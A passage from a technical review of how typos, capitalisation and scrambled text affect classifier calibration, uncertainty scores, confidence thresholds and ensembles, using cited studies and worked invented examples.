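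Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide calibration errors. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 texts that a language model had written and labelled. On questions with twelve options, its average confidence was 0.95 but its accuracy was 0.72. On questions with three to five options, it was underconfident by about 0.05. These errors partly cancelled when all the questions were pooled, so the pooled ECE was 0.073, about half the average for the separate groups. If noise made one group more overconfident and another less underconfident, the pooled ECE could stay much the same.

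### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures need no bins and take the whole set of probabilities into account. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ for text $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, they are

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-y_{ij})^2
\qquad
\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln p_{i,\text{right}}$$

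Lower is better for both. These are the scores for the shop's three messages from the start, whose right class is always refund:

| Message | Probability of refund | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| One typo | 0.67 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| Two typos | 0.13 | 1.360 | 2.04 |

Statisticians call both measures strictly proper, meaning a classifier gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of messages of a certain kind are about refunds and the rest are about deliveries. A classifier that gives refund a probability of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.42. Giving 0.9 or 0.5 instead worsens the expected score to 0.50.

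The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score of one prediction can't exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit. If the right class gets a probability of 0.0001, the log loss is 9.2, so a few such predictions can dominate the average. Log loss is therefore useful when a single confident mistake would do great harm.

But log loss is infinite if the right class gets a probability of exactly zero. This can happen with Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In Brom and Weigang's test, 4 of the 728 Portuguese answers that Jev gave with a probability of 1.00 were wrong. Anyone who calculates log loss from rounded probabilities has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

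The Brier score, where lower is better, helps interpret the odd last step in Zhang and colleagues' results. They don't report it, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that every prediction had the average confidence and that the remaining probability was spread evenly over the other five emotions. The score would then rise slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92, which doesn't suggest an improvement. By this estimate, BERT's probabilities at the highest noise level were worse than ignoring the tweets and giving each emotion a probability of one sixth, which would score 0.83.

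The Brier score can rise even if calibration doesn't get worse, because it also rises when a classifier makes more mistakes. For the 100 invented messages, the score is the average squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It is 0.084 on the clean text and 0.210 on the noisy text. Changing the confidence levels on the noisy text to their actual accuracies, 0.80 and 0.50, would only lower the score to 0.187, so less than a fifth of the rise comes from miscalibration and the rest from the loss of accuracy. ECE is still needed to separate the two effects.

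### Newer models under noise

Few recent studies measure how noise affects calibration. Kasa and colleagues, for instance, tested their models' noise tolerance and calibration in separate experiments. They couldn't calculate expected calibration error (ECE) for their diffusion model because it gave only all-or-nothing answers.

Delaunay's appendix reports how typos changed the ECE of Tev1-0.8B. There were 150 texts in each group.

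| Content words with typos | e-SNLI | HANS | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.015 | 0.000 | +0.005 |
| 10% | +0.002 | +0.054 | 0.000 |
| 20% | +0.049 | +0.059 | −0.001 |

At the highest typo rate, calibration got worse on the two sets of sentence pairs, which also lost the most accuracy, and stayed the same on the patient notes. But the 95% intervals for all nine changes include zero, so each change could be due to chance.

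When Delaunay turned the HANS task into a yes-or-no question, the heaviest typos lowered accuracy by 14 points, but ECE fell by 0.017, a change well within the range of chance. The model had a bigger calibration problem than typos, since its ECE on clean text was already 0.189 on HANS, compared with 0.037 on e-SNLI.

Capital letters did more measurable harm in Khan and Misri's tests. Putting the text in upper case raised the released Laya's ECE, averaged over question types, from 0.170 to 0.260. For Maya-v1, a version with further training, ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.202. Maya-v1 was still better calibrated than Laya, but the gap between them shrank from 0.114 to 0.058. Capitals can matter because a case-sensitive tokenizer may split "REFUND" quite differently from "refund". A company whose angrier customers write in capitals would therefore have greatly overestimated how well calibrated Maya-v1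 was if it had tested the model only on neatly written text.

The French tests by Yu and colleagues did not show that noise worsened calibration, but the noise reduced their models' accuracy so little that the gap between confidence and accuracy could hardly have grown even if confidence had stayed the same.

How a system calculates its confidence may affect calibration as much as the noise does. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two diffusion language models, which fill in an answer in any order, with two ordinary models that write from left to right. The tasks were trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, of which only the last is close to classification. The paper tested 32 ways of altering the prompts, including typos, deleted words and lookalike letters. With 30% noise, the diffusion models' accuracy collapsed while their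 confidence stayed at 0.93 or above, whereas the ordinary models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

This is the clearest case of confidence failing to respond to noise, but the comparison isn't quite fair because confidence means something different for the two kinds of model. For the diffusion models, it is how predictable each token is given the rest of the answer, so a fluent wrong answer scores very high. For the ordinary models, it is how probable each token was given only the text before it.

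Some of the calibration figures are inconsistent. The diffusion model Dream had an accuracy of 19.0% and an average confidence of 0.983 on clean mathematics questions. That gap means its ECE must be at least 0.79, but the paper gives 0.183. Perhaps the figures come from different sets of answers. The figures for the other diffusion model, LLaDA, are consistent. On the science questions, it had an accuracy of 86.0%, an average confidence of 1.000 and an ECE of 0.140.

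### Models that start out underconfident

Overconfidence is common but not universal, even among models with the same name. Brom and Weigang tested several versions of Laya on the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in English and Portuguese. The last column follows from the temperature they fitted for each version.

| Version of Laya | Language | Accuracy | ECE | Fitted temperature | Direction |
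|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Portuguese | 73.1% | 0.110 | 1.77 | Overconfident |
| English | Portuguese | 73.6% | 0.051 | 1.10 | Overconfident |
| English | English | 88.7% | 0.059 | 0.75 | Underconfident |
| Typed-decisions | English | 90.1% | 0.232 | 0.40 | Underconfident |

The typed-decisions version was right nine times in ten, but if it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was only about 0.67. Delaunay found milder underconfidence with the emergency notes. Clef-27B, the largest model he tested, sorted all 300 notes correctly with an average confidence of 0.927. A classifier that makes no mistakes can't be overconfident, so Clef-27B's entire ECE of 0.073 came from underconfidence.

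The English version of Laya went from underconfident to slightly overconfident when the requests were in Portuguese. Its accuracy dropped by 15 points, yet its ECE was marginally lower than in English. ECE measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so it doesn't show this shift to overconfidence.

Typos could improve an underconfident model's calibration while making it less accurate. Tev1-4B, for example, was right on 98% of the clean patient notes and had an ECE of 0.108, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 0.87. If typos lowered its accuracy to 90% and its confidence to 0.84, the gap between them would shrink from 0.11 to 0.06, even though the model would make five times as many mistakes. With more noise, the gap would close and the model would then become overconfident.

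Wrong labels in the training data can make a model underconfident rather than overconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points, with an ECE of 7.0 points. After training with 10% of the labels wrong, a model was underconfident by 4.6 points, but its ECE was almost the same at 6.4. With 40% wrong, it was underconfident by 24.3 points. There was only one training run at each level of label noise, and part of the effect may come from the software, which adjusted each model's confidence using data with the same wrong labels.

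A company that finds a high ECE on its customers' messages should check whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident before looking for a cause. Typos are a plausible explanation for overconfidence. If the classifier is underconfident, a spelling corrector is unlikely to fix the problem, and the training labels are worth checking first.

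## Whether uncertainty scores still flag errors on noisy text

A shop that sends messages to an employee when its classifier has low confidence needs the classifier to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this.

### Maximum probability and entropy

An uncertainty score should be higher for predictions that are more likely to be wrong. The simplest is one minus the maximum probability, which is the probability of the chosen class. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

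$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when the classes have equal shares. With three classes, the maximum is about 1.10. These are the scores for the shop's three messages:

| Message | Prediction | One minus maximum probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | Right | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| One typo | Right | 0.33 | 0.83 |
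| Two typos | Wrong | 0.23 | 0.70 |

By both scores, the wrong prediction looks safer than the right one with one typo.

Maximum probability and entropy always rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 is less certain by maximum probability than one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. It is more certain by entropy, because its entropy is 0.69 and the other's is 0.95.

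### Ranking errors and being calibrated

The usual measure of uncertainty quality is AUROC for error detection, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If $U_{\text{wrong}}$ and $U_{\text{right}}$ are the uncertainty scores of a random wrong prediction and a random right one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(U_{\text{wrong}} = U_{\text{right}})$$

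Perfect separation of wrong from right predictions gives 1, and random uncertainty scores give 0.5. The shop's three messages give 0.5, because the wrong prediction is more uncertain than only one of the two right ones.

A classifier can have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. In the invented example used to illustrate calibration error (ECE), the classifier got 71 of 100 noisy messages right: 56 of the 70 with a confidence of 0.95, and 15 of the 30 with a confidence of 0.65.

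| Confidence on the noisy messages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65, as the classifier gave them | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 and 0.50, corrected to match the accuracy of each group | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.71 for every message | 0 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the calibration error but doesn't change how the messages rank by uncertainty, so it doesn't help find the mistakes. The AUROC was 0.75 on the clean versions of these messages, so the noise worsened the ranking as well as the calibration.

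Real models show the same independence between calibration and error ranking. On clean English requests, Brom and Weigang measured an AUROC of 0.894 for Jev and 0.884 for the typed-decisions version of Laya, although Laya's ECE was 0.232 and Jev's only 0.019. Laya's confidence scores were far too low, but they still ranked its mistakes below its correct answers about as well as Jev's did.

### The trade between coverage and error

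Selective prediction means answering only when the confidence $C$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, and sending the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of messages that the software answers, and risk is its error rate on them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{messages with } C \ge \tau}{\text{all messages}}
\qquad
\text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions with } C \ge \tau}{\text{messages with } C \ge \tau}$$

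With a threshold of 0.75, the software handles 80 of the 100 clean messages and gets 4 wrong, a risk of 5%. It handles 70 of the 100 noisy messages and gets 14 wrong, a risk of 20%. With noisy messages, the employee has 50% more to check, and customers still receive more than three times as many wrong automatic answers.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, but with diminishing returns. In Brom and Weigang's main test, Jev got 53 of 1,000 clean Portuguese requests wrong. Sending the least confident 10% to a person would catch 32 of these errors, or about one for every three requests checked. Checking the next 10% would catch about one error for every six requests, leaving almost none.

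A risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. The area under it is the average risk, so a smaller area is better. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

### Noticing noise and finding the errors in it

An uncertainty score can show that a batch of messages is unusually noisy, and it can pick out the wrong predictions within the batch. Zhang and colleagues reported that BERT's average entropy rose on noisy text, which is evidence only that the score can show a batch is noisy.

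Suppose a classifier gives every clean message a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 90% of them, and gives every noisy message 0.60 and is right on 60%. Average entropy rises sharply when noisy messages arrive, so the shop notices the noise. But every noisy message has the same score, so the AUROC for detecting errors within the noisy batch is 0.5, and an employee can't use the scores to choose which of those messages to check.

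If a researcher pools 100 messages of each kind, the AUROC is 0.70, because the noisy messages have both lower confidence and more errors. A score that only separates noisy text from clean text can therefore look useful for finding errors when it is tested on a mixture of the two. Such a score may still help a shop that receives a few garbled messages among many clean ones, but it doesn't help a shop whose customers nearly all make typos.

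Few studies report AUROC on clean and noisy text separately. *Unsure but Certain* (August 2026) does so for the diffusion language model LLaDA on school mathematics problems. The AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.666 on clean problems to 0.633 on problems with real human typos, and to 0.575 on problems where a program had swapped characters.

The swaps also reduced accuracy much more. LLaDA solved 37% of the problems with swapped characters and 76.5% of those with human typos, where the numbers were left intact. This suggests that confidence becomes a worse guide to errors as noise does more damage. But LLaDA's confidence was a poor guide even on clean problems, and solving mathematics problems is quite different from choosing between a few classes.

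### More elaborate scores

Softmax probabilities can't distinguish a message with no evidence from one with strong evidence for two classes, since both can get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Evidential learning tries to separate them. The network produces an amount of evidence $e_j \ge 0$ for each of the $k$ classes, and from these come the probabilities and an uncertainty $u$:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(e_j+1) \qquad p_j = \frac{e_j+1}{S} \qquad u = \frac{k}{S}$$

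| Evidence for two classes | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.10 |

This is attractive for misspelt text, because unfamiliar fragments should provide little evidence for any class. However, the last row shows that uncertainty can be low even when the evidence is evenly split and the prediction is no better than a guess.

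In *Beyond Semantics*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Reddit posts that people had labelled as showing stress or not. Their system combines BERT's analysis of each post with three analyses by a Llama model, of the writer's symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. They deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped characters with a probability of 5% to 25% per character. At 25%, about three quarters of five-letter words contain an error, far more than in ordinary typing.

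The system flagged its errors better than all the comparison methods, including Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and an ensemble, and a simpler evidential network also did well. Under noise, wrong predictions still had higher uncertainty than right ones, but the uncertainty of right predictions rose too. A threshold chosen on clean posts would therefore send more correct predictions to a person on noisy posts.

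On clean posts, the AUROC for error detection was 0.81 for the new system and 0.78 for the simpler evidential one, but only 0.41 to 0.58 for the other methods. Yet those other methods told stressed posts from unstressed ones almost as well as the new system did. A two-class model that good should usually have probabilities closer to 0.5 when it is wrong, so its maximum probability should flag errors much better than chance. The researchers may have scored these methods by another measure, such as how much repeated predictions differ. If so, the test doesn't show that evidential learning improves on maximum probability.

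Maximum probability has been hard to outperform in earlier work. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared it with MC dropout, softened training labels and separate models trained to predict whether BERT was right. The comparison used 17 datasets, some similar to the training data, some from other sources and some designed to make models fail.

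None of the alternatives consistently did much better than maximum probability. On language inference, MC dropout improved the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of only 0.28 points out of 100 when the data resembled the training data. On the difficult sets, every alternative did worse than maximum probability. Varshney and colleagues plausibly suggest that MC dropout failed there because averaging many poor predictions doesn't produce a good confidence estimate. Most of the difficult sets change the wording or structure of sentences rather than the spelling, so these results are only indirect evidence about typos.

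The more recent *Unsure but Certain* also tested a separate readout from LLaDA, which raised the AUROC on problems with human typos from 0.633 to 0.781. The model apparently contained information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. A company choosing a score for an ordinary classifier should still start with maximum probability, which needs no extra computation, and switch only if another score flags more errors on the company's own noisy messages.

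### Thresholds chosen on clean text

A company that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 can expect at least 95% of them to be right if the model is well calibrated. However, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, though often only slightly. Choosing the threshold from a sample of labelled messages is safer, but this can also fail if the sample is clean and later messages are noisy.

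Brom and Weigang measured how often it fails. They used voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE in English and Portuguese. Each request came with the right answer and four wrong options. They altered the requests in five ways:

- keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, made by hitting a neighbouring key or by deleting, doubling or transposing letters
- swapped adjacent words
- lower case without punctuation
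- removed accents
- a mixture of typos with the other three changes

The target was for at least 95% of accepted answers to be right. The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold that reaches 95% on the labelled sample, but a threshold can reach 95% on that sample by chance. Even on clean text, this method missed its target in 39% to 53% of trials whenever the target was demanding enough to matter.

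For the noise tests, Brom and Weigang therefore used a stricter rule. If $c$ of the $n$ accepted answers in the sample are right, the distribution $\text{Beta}(c+1,\, n-c+1)$ describes the plausible values of the true accuracy. A threshold passes only if at least 95% of this distribution lies above the target. This requires at least 58 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

They drew 1,000 samples of clean requests, chose a threshold from each, and applied it to 1,000 other requests. The last two columns of the table give the share of thresholds for which fewer than 95% of the accepted answers were right. All the noise here affects 10% of words.

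| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, typos | Accuracy, mixed noise | Target missed, clean | Target missed, mixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
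| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |

Mixed noise cost Jev only 1.3 points of accuracy in English, yet three quarters of the thresholds stopped meeting the target. The explanation is the slack, which is the amount of accuracy that the accepted answers can lose before they miss the target:

$$\text{slack} = \text{accuracy of accepted answers on clean text} - \text{target}$$

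Jev was more than 95% accurate on clean English, so the rule could set a low threshold that accepted over 99% of requests. About 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the 95% target. Because so few requests went to a person, accuracy on the accepted answers fell by nearly the full 1.3 points.

Jev got 948 of the 1,000 noisy requests right. Raising accuracy on the accepted answers to 95% meant rejecting at least three of the 52 wrong answers without rejecting many right ones, and most thresholds didn't do this.

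The 75% figure exaggerates the failure. A threshold that accepted every request would have missed the target by only 0.2 points. Chance could also have decided whether the target was met, because Jev's answers can vary. In one test that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of its 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the same requests. The slack is therefore more useful than the exact failure rate.

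The fine-tuned Laya missed the target by more. In Portuguese, it accepted almost every request, and mixed noise raised its errors from 27 to 61 per 1,000 requests, when the target allowed 50.

Jev was less accurate in Portuguese than in English, both with and without noise, but its thresholds failed far less often in Portuguese. The lower accuracy on clean text probably explains this. It led to a higher threshold, which sent more requests to a person and so gave more protection when the text was noisy.

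The released Laya lost over seven points in English, yet its thresholds failed in only 18% of draws. A weak model needs a high threshold to reach the 95% target, so Laya probably answered only a small share of the requests. Brom and Weigang also count the target as met when no threshold qualifies and the software answers nothing. A low failure rate is therefore not very informative without the share of requests answered.

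The thresholds became unreliable in 9 of 12 conditions for Jev and 11 of 12 for the fine-tuned Laya. These conditions covered typos and mixed noise, each at three rates in both languages. A rule with a stronger mathematical guarantee failed in the same way, because that guarantee also assumes that later messages resemble the sample. Swapping adjacent words or removing punctuation alone changed accuracy very little.

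Missing the target doesn't prove that a model has become worse at ranking its errors. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, on clean and noisy text alike. If the model's overall accuracy is $A$, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{0.9A}{0.9A + 0.4(1-A)}$$

This is 97.7% when $A$ is 95%, but 92.7% when $A$ is 85%. The ranking is equally good in both cases, so the accepted answers miss the target only because there are more wrong answers to catch. Brom and Weigang's AUROC figures of 0.80 to 0.96 are for clean text, so they don't show whether noise also makes the ranking worse.

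The slack also explains the results in other languages. With thresholds chosen on English requests, Jev met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Its accuracy was at most 1.1 points below English in those 8 and at least 1.2 points below in the other 43. Its ECE never rose above 0.030, so checking calibration would not have revealed the failures.

Accuracy can be an equally poor warning. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance, but half of the thresholds chosen for a target of 90% then failed. When the fine-tuned Laya classified Portuguese news texts as fake or real, typos did not lower its accuracy, but removing punctuation lowered it by 34 points, although this had hardly mattered for voice commands. Laya had learned to rely on punctuation because the fake articles in its training data contained more quotation and exclamation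 marks than the real ones.

Regularly choosing a new threshold from recent labelled messages worked much better. Brom and Weigang simulated a stream in which the share of noisy Portuguese requests rose and fell every 2,000 messages. When they chose a new threshold for every 500 messages, the accepted answers missed the target in under 1% of these periods. A cheaper method, which only updated its estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, missed it in 51%. But choosing new thresholds required people to label about a third of all messages, which many companies couldn't afford.

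None of this protects against deliberate attacks. A single typo chosen by a search program could overturn decisions that the fine-tuned Laya had made with a median confidence of 0.9993.

### Confidence when the meaning is gone

Noise can also be so severe that a text no longer makes sense. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested classifiers on such text by sorting, reversing or shuffling the words of sentences, among other changes. One film review became "a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise much n't that the to wo". Crowd workers judged 94% of the alphabetically sorted sentences to be meaningless.

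After sorting, RoBERTa kept its original answer on 83% of film reviews and 79% of sentence pairs from MNLI, a language inference test. Its confidence across all the changes averaged 0.99 on the reviews and 0.95 on MNLI. In one MNLI example, shuffling the second sentence raised its confidence from 0.9948 to 0.9960.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a meaningless text has no correct label, so a reliable model should give each of $N$ classes a probability of $1/N$, or 0.50 on the reviews and 0.33 on MNLI. When they asked people to classify altered MNLI pairs as best they could, people were right on 35%, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% of the original pairs.

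A text can lose its meaning and still contain evidence of its label. "Boring", "awful" and "waste" suggest a negative review in any order. RoBERTa trained only on reviews with shuffled words classified 92% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 94% after ordinary training. If the correct label is the one the reviewer originally meant, the model's confidence should match how often it recovers that label, which could be well over half the time.

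RoBERTa was overconfident even by this more generous standard. With every type of change, it kept its original answer on at most 85% of the altered reviews, and 6% of its original answers were wrong. Even if its new answers had corrected all of those mistakes, it would have been right on at most 91% of the altered reviews, but its average confidence was 99%.

The right standard for judging a classifier's confidence depends on where the text came from. A scrambled message from a customer still has a correct class, because the customer wants something, so the confidence should match how often the classifier gets such messages right. A page of random characters from a broken scanner has no correct class, so the classifier should either spread its probability evenly across the classes or reject the page.

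Better calibration on normal text doesn't seem to be enough to make uncertainty scores flag errors on noisy text. Gupta and colleagues tried three methods that lowered RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI, but the model kept its original answers on reordered sentences almost as often as before. This is a weak test because it counts repeated answers rather than measuring confidence. One of the methods, temperature scaling, can't change the model's answers, because it never changes which class has the highest probability.

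Their test of thresholds is more convincing. After temperature scaling, a threshold on the maximum probability detected only 36% of the meaningless reviews and 58% of the meaningless MNLI pairs. Training the model with an extra class for invalid text raised these figures to 96% and 97%, but lowered accuracy on normal text by one to two points.

The model trained on the same kinds of changes it faced in the test. New kinds of damage might be harder for it to recognise, although the researchers report that training on one kind can help with others. A shop would also have to decide how much damage makes a message invalid. If the classifier learned to reject anything with two typos, an employee would have to read many messages that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

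## Ensembles compared with single networks

Two copies of a classifier trained from different random starting weights might process the fragments of a misspelt word such as "refnd" differently and choose different classes. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can therefore serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

### How deep ensembles and MC dropout work

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the following procedure:

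1. Give several copies of a network different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the full training set.
3. Run every new message through all the copies and average their probabilities.

MC dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. For MC dropout, they do this instead:

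1. Leave dropout on after training.
2. Run each message through the network several times, with different units off each time.
3. Average the probabilities from these passes.

With $M$ members, which can be separate networks or passes through one network, the averaged probability of class $j$ is

$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mj}$$

### Mutual information

An averaged probability near 0.5 can mean that every member is unsure or that the members contradict each other. Mutual information separates the two. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

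$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If all the members give the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero, however unsure the members are. If they give different probabilities, averaging evens them out, so the entropy of the average is higher than the members' average entropy. With two classes, the mutual information is highest when half of the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. It is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

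Suppose three networks classify noisy messages as being about either a refund or account access. All the numbers are invented.

| Probability of refund from each member | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

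If the first message is about a refund, the ensemble prevents a mistake. The network that gave refund a probability of 0.20 alone would have chosen account access with a confidence of 0.80, which is above the shop's threshold of 0.75. The ensemble's averaged prediction has a confidence of only 0.57, so the message goes to an employee.

Suppose the message in the last row is really about account access. All three networks then make the same error. Because their average is as confident as they are and the mutual information is almost zero, the software handles the message and nobody notices.

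In theory, high mutual information marks messages that a better-trained model could classify, while uncertainty shared by all the members marks messages that are inherently ambiguous. In practice, plain entropy can be a better warning than mutual information. *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, by Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues, used MC dropout to detect unfamiliar kinds of text and found that the Bayesian measures underestimated uncertainty and entropy did better.

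### The argument for ensembles

The argument that ensembles handle noise better goes roughly like this:

1. Members make different mistakes on noisy text.
2. Averaging therefore lowers confidence on the messages that they get wrong.
3. So calibration and error detection decline more slowly than in a single network.

For the Brier score, where lower is better, the benefit of averaging is exactly equal to the amount of disagreement:

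$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{Brier}(p_m)}_{\text{average member}} - \underbrace{\text{Brier}(\bar{p})}_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}(p_{mj}-\bar{p}_j)^2$$

On the first message in the table, the members' average Brier score is 0.54 and the ensemble's is 0.38. On the last message, both scores round to 1.84, and the ensemble's is better by only about 0.0001.

An ensemble's score worsens more slowly than its members' scores only if the members disagree more as noise increases. If they disagree as much on clean text as on noisy text, the ensemble outperforms them by the same amount on both, and its score worsens just as fast as theirs.

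Ensembling can make calibration better or worse. An ensemble's confidence can't be higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower if they disagree. This helps if the members are overconfident, which is common on noisy text. But it would probably make underconfident models even more underconfident. One such model, the typed-decisions version of Laya, was right 90% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.67.

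### Do the members really make different mistakes?

*Uncertainty Methods*, a technical introduction, attributes the success of ensembles to their members making uncorrelated errors. This is plausible for networks trained from scratch, but less so for fine-tuned ones. Five copies of BERT all split the typo "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", and all start fine-tuning with the same vectors for these pieces. Their training usually differs only in the starting weights of the new classification layer, the order of the training examples and the random dropout.

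A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose typos shift each member's log-odds by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and the shifts of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average shift is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging five members removes 80% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 16% if the correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would remove only 20%. This calculation is approximate because deep ensembles average probabilities rather than log-odds, but adding members still can't remove an error that they all share.

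Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned ensemble members agree too much. *C-LoRA* (2025) tests ensembles of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the large model unchanged. On one of six sets of common-sense questions, the ensemble had an accuracy of 69.0% and an ECE of 28.7 points. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 97.7%, which would mean that its members could not have disagreed much, even though almost a third of the ensemble's answers were wrong. These questions had no added noise, and typos might have made the members disagree more.

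*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared models in three languages and found that ensembles and pretrained models gave the best results overall. In individual sequences, however, the total uncertainty seemed to come largely from ambiguity in the data and not from uncertainty about the model, which is what disagreement among an ensemble's members measures.

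Some recent "deep ensembles" share even more of their weights. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) and *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) both describe training three classifiers on top of one shared BERT to save computation. Every member processes a typo with the same BERT, and only the final classifier differs. These ensembles were better than MC dropout at recognising unfamiliar text, but they can't show how typos would affect separately fine-tuned networks. Averaging one model's answers to several differently worded prompts has the same weakness, because every prompt goes through the same weights.

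Combining models with different tokenizers, such as BERT, RoBERTa and a character-level model, would probably produce more disagreement about misspelt words. None of the studies in this section tested this.

### Tests with unfamiliar subjects

Much of the reputation of ensembles for handling shifted data comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared a single network with a ten-member ensemble, MC dropout and several other methods on image, text and advertising data.

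The text test used a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, trained on 10 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. It classified 95.5% of new posts about those topics correctly. Posts about the other ten topics, or sentences from an unrelated collection, were then mixed in. The ensemble had the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and it was the only method with consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics. MC dropout also separated familiar from unfamiliar posts better than the single network did. Dropout in the last layer alone did worse than the single network and assigned higher confidence to wrong answers, which is another reason to doubt ensembles whose members share almost all their weights.

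But this test is quite different from one with typos. A post about an eleventh topic belongs to none of the ten classes, so a method can do well just by flagging the post as unfamiliar. A misspelt refund request still has a correct class, and the shop needs to know whether the classifier gave the right label. The networks also learned their word vectors from scratch, so the members of an ensemble could differ more than copies of BERT can.

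*Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification* (Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues, 2022) makes a much broader comparison on text, covering 28 variants of six basic methods, with six datasets, two network architectures and five random seeds. *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding* (Van Landeghem, 2024) reports that an ensemble whose members each used MC dropout and learned their own dropout rates was best at handling new classes and detecting text from other domains. It did well even with fewer members. This suggests that separate training and dropout produce different kinds of disagreement, but the result again concerns unfamiliar content rather than spelling.

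Recent studies of adapters have the same limitation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports matching or beating ensembles with a fraction of the computation, but it tests this on questions about other subjects, such as law and health. In C-LoRA's tests, the ensemble was generally more accurate on unfamiliar subjects, while C-LoRA was better calibrated.

Even that advantage in calibration may not carry over to other models. The C-LoRA paper reports an ECE of 12.5 points on chemistry questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested the same method with Llama 3.1 8B and measured 26.5 points.

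### Tests closer to typing noise

The test by Ovadia and colleagues that most resembles word noise used advertising data instead of text. Their networks predicted whether people would click on an advertisement, partly from 26 categorical features whose values might be words or codes. The researchers replaced these values with random ones at increasing rates, which is similar to replacing words in a text with random words.

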